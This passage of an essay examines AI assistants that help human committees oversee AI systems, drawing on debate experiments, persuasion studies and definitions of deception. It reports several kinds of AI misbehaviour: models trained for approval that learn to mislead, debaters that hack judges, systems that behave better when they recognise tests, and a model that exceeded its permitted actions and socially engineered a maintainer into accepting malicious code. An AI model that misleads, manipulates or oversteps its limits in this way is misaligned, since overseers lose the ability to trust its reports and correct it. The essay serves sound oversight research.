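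*Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts these findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, members respond to a statement rather than to one another. A committee that must work together through a crisis may need the trust that comes from direct discussion.

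For overseeing AI, the larger problem is that the study measured endorsement. Researchers can't look up whether the voting age should be lowered, so a statement that everyone accepts may be the best available result. But whether a system is misaligned is a question of fact, and a statement that both a worried committee member and a confident one accept could easily be vaguer than either's own view. The method seems better suited to Direction 24 in ARCHES, which is about finding plans that people can accept while still disagreeing about the facts.

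The Habermas Machine also predicts how each member would vote, which is a simple version of what Direction 22 proposes. A committee that used it to discuss a shutdown would give it the information that Direction 21 is meant to protect.

### Panels of judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy instead. Its five experiments with people had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and machines that print human tissue. Each participant chose which of two statements was true, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and chose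 again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
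| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote in panels of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains from debate in the second row and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. In that debate experiment, 21% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy moved slightly more people towards the wrong answer than the right one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues also found that debate helped judges and consultancy did not.

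The headline gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates the benefit. People in both discussion experiments read the same kind of debate, and before they talked to anyone their accuracy had risen by only 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. The pooled gain across the three experiments is about 10 points. The debate group also began well below chance, which left more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the consultancy group's. Accuracy on related questions was not significantly better than guessing, although Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to them.

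Live discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes, with a researcher as a neutral coordinator. About as many people switched to the wrong answer as to the right one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, also became more confident without a significant gain in accuracy.

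Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels after the experiments, so the members never met as a panel. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the answers those people had given before any discussion. Members' individual accuracy rose by about 13 points after the debate, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 19. The larger gain makes sense because a vote can correct one member's mistake if the other two are right.

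The case for weighting votes by confidence is weaker, because this method beat a simple majority by only two panels out of 72 and had the same lead before the debate. Still, among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. Because discussion raised confidence without improving accuracy, a committee that wants to use members' confidence should probably record it before they talk.

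Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges, instructing each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. In three-judge panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, minority judges given the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief switched to it 17.7% of the time. The figures for seven-judge panels were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring consensus increased conformity and lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49% to 44%.

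The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models. With seven judges, mistaken minorities switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time, and correct minorities switched to a wrong one 11.1% of the time. Discussion also raised the accuracy of these panels from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped. In the uniform panels, the difference between the two switching rates was not statistically significant on its own, but the contrast between uniform and mixed panels of seven was.

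Copies of one model share blind spots to a degree that people rarely do, so these figures don't measure human committees. The figures are more relevant to a committee that consults several AI assistants, since three copies of one model may provide little more than one opinion.

### Colleagues compared with AI advice

A smaller experiment found more benefit from talking. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students. Some worked alone with an AI adviser and the rest in teams of four. The researchers simulated the adviser, scripting it to give 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones, with the first nine all right to build trust. Everyone answered privately before seeing its advice or talking to anyone.

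Students working alone with the adviser finished at 69%, almost exactly the adviser's 68%. Teams that saw the advice before discussing each puzzle reached 79%, and teams that saw it afterwards reached 75%. Neither team score was significantly better than the adviser's, because there were so few teams.

Natali and colleagues' figures do not clearly support their conclusion that deliberation with peers is the strongest aid to performance. In the teams that talked first, combining the members' private answers by confidence gave 38 errors. Discussion removed 6 of these, and the AI's advice, with another minute to consider it, removed a further 13. However, teams were less likely than individuals to make a mistake by following the AI's advice, and teams that talked first were the least likely.

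The comparison between the two orders is also uneven. Teams that saw the advice first started with better private answers and had two minutes to discuss the advice, while teams that talked first had only one. Natali and colleagues suspect that the teams that talked first had already settled on a shared answer and gave the advice too little attention.

Discussion may have helped here and not in Carro and colleagues' study because the questions were of a different type. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but someone who knows the history of supersonic flight can only assert it to people who can't check it. Judging an AI system involves both kinds of question. A committee can check a flaw in the reasoning of a safety report together, but it may be unable to resolve members' differing intuitions about how a new model will behave.

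### Judge privately, then argue, then vote

For a committee deciding whether to approve an AI system, this evidence favours asking each member for a private judgement and confidence level before they hear from the assistant or one another. Members would then read arguments for both answers and judge privately again, and the committee would combine these second judgements by vote. Carro and colleagues' most accurate panels followed this sequence, but only in theory. No experiment has tested it with a committee that had a real system to approve.

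The members should exchange evidence as well as arguments before the second judgement. Otherwise, like the two overseers with one test result each, they may vote unanimously for an answer that their combined evidence would rule out. Open discussion is useful, particularly for points that members can demonstrate to one another. The committee can then compare the second judgements with the first private ones to see who changed their mind, and ask whether new evidence or the wish to agree was responsible.

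A majority vote also doesn't suit every decision, because two members of three can outvote the one who has correctly noticed a danger. Critch and Krueger leave open whether a shutdown should require everyone's consent or any one member should be able to order it. They note that members who shut a system down too readily could make it useless, and that a malicious person could abuse the power. A committee could require a majority to approve a system but let any member delay approval until the others have examined their objection.

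Private ballots would also help the worried member in the scenario for Direction 21, who could vote for a shutdown without proposing one aloud. That works only if the system under review cannot read the ballots.

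## Checking whether the assistant misleads the people it helps

Critch and Krueger warn that AI-assisted deliberation, although it can improve overseers' judgement, could also deceive them or distract them from important safety considerations, either by accident or because someone intended it. They compare the distraction to social media, which many users say holds their attention in ways they do not endorse. An assistant might similarly keep a review team busy with minor faults while a serious one goes unexamined, without stating anything false.

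They also worry that people might come to rely on AI more than on one another when deliberating, and that trust between people would gradually weaken. That would remove a safeguard, since a sceptical colleague may be the only person who notices that an assistant has misled everyone else.

A misleading assistant could also add to a risk outside Direction 4's scope, Type 1e (voluntary deployment). This type includes cases where developers who normally care about human welfare release a dangerous system because "morally confusing arguments" have convinced them to. Critch and Krueger note that an AI system might produce those arguments.

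### Knowledge that serves both help and deception

To help someone think, an assistant needs a model of what they believe (Direction 7, human belief inference) and of how their mind works (Direction 8, human cognitive models). ARCHES illustrates Direction 8 with Alice, who runs a law firm, and her assistant Bob. A company sends Alice a long email that ends by asking whether she would take it on as a client. She replies only "Thanks for the update." Bob guesses that she never reached the last line and prompts her to reread it. He can help because he knows where Alice's attention is likely to run out, but a dishonest Bob could use the same knowledge to hide something from her.

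Critch and Krueger argue that anyone with a sufficiently detailed model of a person could work out what to show or tell that person to convince them of something. A system that could deceive all of society might become prepotent through social skill alone, but even one that could deceive only a few people might trick its creators into deploying it too early. Deceiving a few people takes much less ability than deceiving a society, and an assistant has more information about its own users than about almost anyone else.

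The explanations in Direction 1 carry a similar danger. Critch and Krueger write that explanations should be used to inform people, "never to appease or convince them". If developers reward a system for convincing explanations, they also reward it for making its mistakes look right. Critch and Krueger therefore want researchers to learn which features of an explanation people like and which improve their judgement. For example, people tend to like simple explanations, but a simple explanation of a complicated decision may leave out the part that went wrong.

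### What counts as misleading

ARCHES suggests that developers may need a measurable definition of "misleading", but does not supply one. An assistant might count as misleading if people are less accurate with it than without it, if they would object to how it influenced them once they learned of it, or if it chooses its words for their effect, regardless of whether they are true. These definitions lead to different verdicts on four hypothetical cases, all involving a dangerous system under review.

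| What the assistant does | Makes people less accurate | People would object | Chooses words for effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on a faulty test result in good faith, and the overseer approves the system | Yes | No | No |
| Lists only the tests that the system passed, to win approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns of danger only because its users reward warnings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Puts the most serious evidence first, which annoys an overseer who wants to approve the system | No | Yes | No |

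Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure. It is fairer to compare overseers who used the assistant with similar people who had no help than with their own earlier opinions, because people's views also change for other reasons (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). But an assistant that helped with 99 routine decisions and lied about the one that mattered would still make its users more accurate on average.

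In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) avoids this problem by judging individual statements. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. This definition covers individual lies, but also honest mistakes. It is hard to apply to statements about a new AI system because nobody yet knows what a fully informed person would conclude about the system.

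The definition based on objections is close to Carroll and colleagues' distinction between persuasion and manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in longer conversations, builds on their work and defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation. But manipulation can also be overt. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work on people who see what is happening. Asking whether people object to the influence handles that case better than asking whether they noticed it.

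Objections are difficult to measure, however. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. The most ambitious form of Direction 4 makes this harder still, because it is unclear how users could give informed assent to an assistant's influence if they cannot fully reason through its arguments.

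Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave the third definition a mathematical form in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains it with a game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only that player knows which. The player defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

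A weak player who retreats invites an attack and earns 1 point. If the player defends instead, they look strong, avoid the attack and earn 2. This is deception under the definition because the player intentionally causes the opponent's decision, and the opponent has a false belief that the player does not share. Beliefs and intentions are inferred from behaviour under this definition. The opponent "believes" the player is strong because the opponent acts as they would if they had seen strength, and would act differently if they had seen weakness. The player "intends" to prevent the attack because a weak player would retreat and earn 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack.

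This definition would not cover an assistant that shared the false belief, however much harm it did. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly objects to definitions that require an intention to trick people, because AI may manipulate people without anyone intending it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures indifference to truth instead, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Its index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability a model gives to each statement and whether it asserts that statement. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts only the statements at 0.9 and 0.1, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs.

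A model that asserted only the two unlikely statements would also score 0.01, so distinguishing a consistent liar from an honest model requires checking the sign of *r*. The index is undefined for an assistant that asserts everything, such as one that calls every system safe. It also misses true statements that mislead. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Liang and colleagues count this kind of statement separately.

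Accuracy seems the most useful of the three definitions for overseeing AI, provided that testers examine the most serious decisions separately. A dangerous system does as much harm if its overseers approve it because of an honest mistake as because of a lie. The other two definitions are more useful for finding out why an assistant misleads people and how to correct it.

Developers could also try to prevent an assistant from influencing people at all, but then it could not help them. Sahbane and colleagues show this with a second game, in which one player sees which of three numbers came up and can earn points only by influencing another player's bet on it. When they removed the first player's influence during training, that player learned nothing. They instead checked each candidate strategy for deception and kept the best honest one, which worked in both games. This was possible because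 the games were small enough to check every situation and the researchers knew the truth in each. When an assistant gives advice about a new AI system, developers cannot check every situation or know the truth in each.

### Training for approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training could make a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

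Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated shopping, where an AI assistant recommended products to customers who could see only the prices. The researchers either told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. Before training for customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it and in 20.9% of cases where the assistant had no information. After training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

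The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed. They concluded that training had weakened its commitment to reporting the truth more than its grasp of the truth. Llama-3-8b is a small, old model, and its training rewarded immediate satisfaction, so the percentages do not predict how often a current assistant would mislead an overseer. But overseers also have preferences, and if a development team gives higher ratings to an assistant that finds the team's new system safe, it may be training the assistant to find every system safe.

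Debate is supposed to limit this problem, but debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues review several 2026 studies of judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues showed that dishonest debaters could win if the judge makes systematic errors, and suggested that a diverse jury might help. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly, than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Debate may therefore be better than that method but still open to exploitation.

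Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgement, but their experiments did not test this danger. The researchers did not train the debaters to win or tell them what the judges believed. People might do worse against an assistant that had learned from thousands of earlier judgements which arguments they accept.

### What persuasion experiments show

Current models are already more persuasive in writing than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. It also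 moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

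The people in these conversations could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer will therefore learn little about whether an assistant is honest or informative by asking overseers how it seems to them. Limiting the length and speed of an assistant's answers would be an easy precaution, but it would also reduce the useful information overseers receive.

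The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. This fading does little to protect an overseer who approves a system an hour after taking the assistant's advice.

Covert persuasion during everyday use seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

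An overseer with a misleading assistant would ask about the exact question they had to decide and read the answer closely, as in the open conversation. But as in the covert condition, they would not know that the assistant was arguing for one side. The experiment did not test this combination, so the small effect of covert persuasion is not very reassuring for oversight.

In both studies, the researchers set the AI up to persuade people about policies. The results show how much influence an assistant could have if its training or instructions led it to persuade people, but not that an assistant meant to inform them would try to. Changing someone's mind about a policy also does not necessarily make their beliefs less accurate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in such studies has not carried over to real-world persuasion.

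At least one AI system, however, has tried to manipulate a reviewer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model working on a cyber security challenge in the summer of 2026 went beyond its permitted actions. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Like the overseers in ARCHES, the maintainer was responsible for deciding whether to accept a system's work.

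### Losing the ability to judge unaided

Even an honest assistant could make its users worse at oversight. Type 2c in ARCHES, human enfeeblement, is the risk that people become physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI. Critch and Krueger expect weaker human decision-making to make several other risks more likely, including unrecognised prepotence and unrecognised misalignment. Someone who has let an assistant do their reasoning for years may not notice when the assistant starts to reason badly.

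ARCHES recommends tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory, so that society would notice a widespread decline. In 2020, much of the research on how internet and media use affects health was observational, which made it hard to turn into clear policy advice.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, compare the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without use. Writing about citizens' assemblies, they distinguish AI that replaces a skill from AI that strengthens it. An assistant that weighs competing views on people's behalf replaces their reasoning, while one that sorts their questions for an expert leaves them to reason about the answers. The distinction is useful for designing an assistant, but they support their case with argument, not measurements of lost skill. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people's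 unaided accuracy improved with practice, but it is not known whether years of relying on an assistant would reverse such a gain.

### How to test an assistant

Since people are poor at noticing when an AI system misleads them, a test should measure their decisions rather than their impressions. It needs cases where the testers know the right answer and the assistant is sometimes wrong. For example, testers could train a hidden flaw into a model and ask overseers whether the model is safe to deploy. In some cases the assistant should make an honest mistake, in others leave out important evidence, and in others deliberately argue for the wrong answer. These cases should be fairly rare, because overseers who expect constant deception will be more careful than in ordinary work.

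The testers then assign overseers at random to judge the cases with or without the assistant. They should report results separately for cases where the assistant was sound and cases where it was misleading, because people often relied too much on wrong advice in the experiments on helping one overseer.

The assistant's developers should not see the cases in advance. Critch and Krueger make this argument about safety tests in general: developers who know every test may fix only the problems that the tests detect. They add that publishing detailed models of human thinking could help companies game tests that use those models.

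A second assistant, ideally from another developer, should examine the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. Testers can then measure how often the two disagree when the first is misleading and when it is sound. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because even models from different developers may have learned similar mistakes or a similar habit of pleasing people.

Every few months, overseers should also judge new cases of similar difficulty without the assistant. The testers can compare these scores with the overseers' earlier unaided scores and with the scores of people who do not use it. If only the assistant's users get worse, they are probably losing skill because they rely on it.

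### How often an assistant must be sound

In an invented example, overseers make the right decision 60% of the time without help. An assistant raises this to 75% when its advice is sound and cuts it to 40% when its advice is misleading. If *s* is the share of cases in which the advice is sound, the assistant breaks even when

75*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 60,

which gives *s* = 20/35, or about 57%. Below that, the overseers would be more accurate without it.

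This treats every error as equally serious. Suppose instead that the misleading advice falls on the gravest decisions, where an error does ten times as much harm. If the advice is sound in 90 of 100 cases, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 71.5%. The assistant prevents 13.5 ordinary errors on average but causes 2 grave ones, which do as much harm as 20 ordinary errors. It therefore does more harm than good, and its advice would have to be sound in more than 93% of cases to reverse that. An assistant that misled people strategically would have the most reason to do so on these decisions.

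Testers can estimate the 60%, 75% and 40% because they control when the assistant is wrong, but not how often it misleads people in real use, and a system that recognises tests might behave better during them. They can still reduce the harm when it does mislead. If a second assistant exposed half of the misleading cases without raising false alarms, and overseers then judged those cases as well as they would have unaided, the required share would fall from 93% to 87%.
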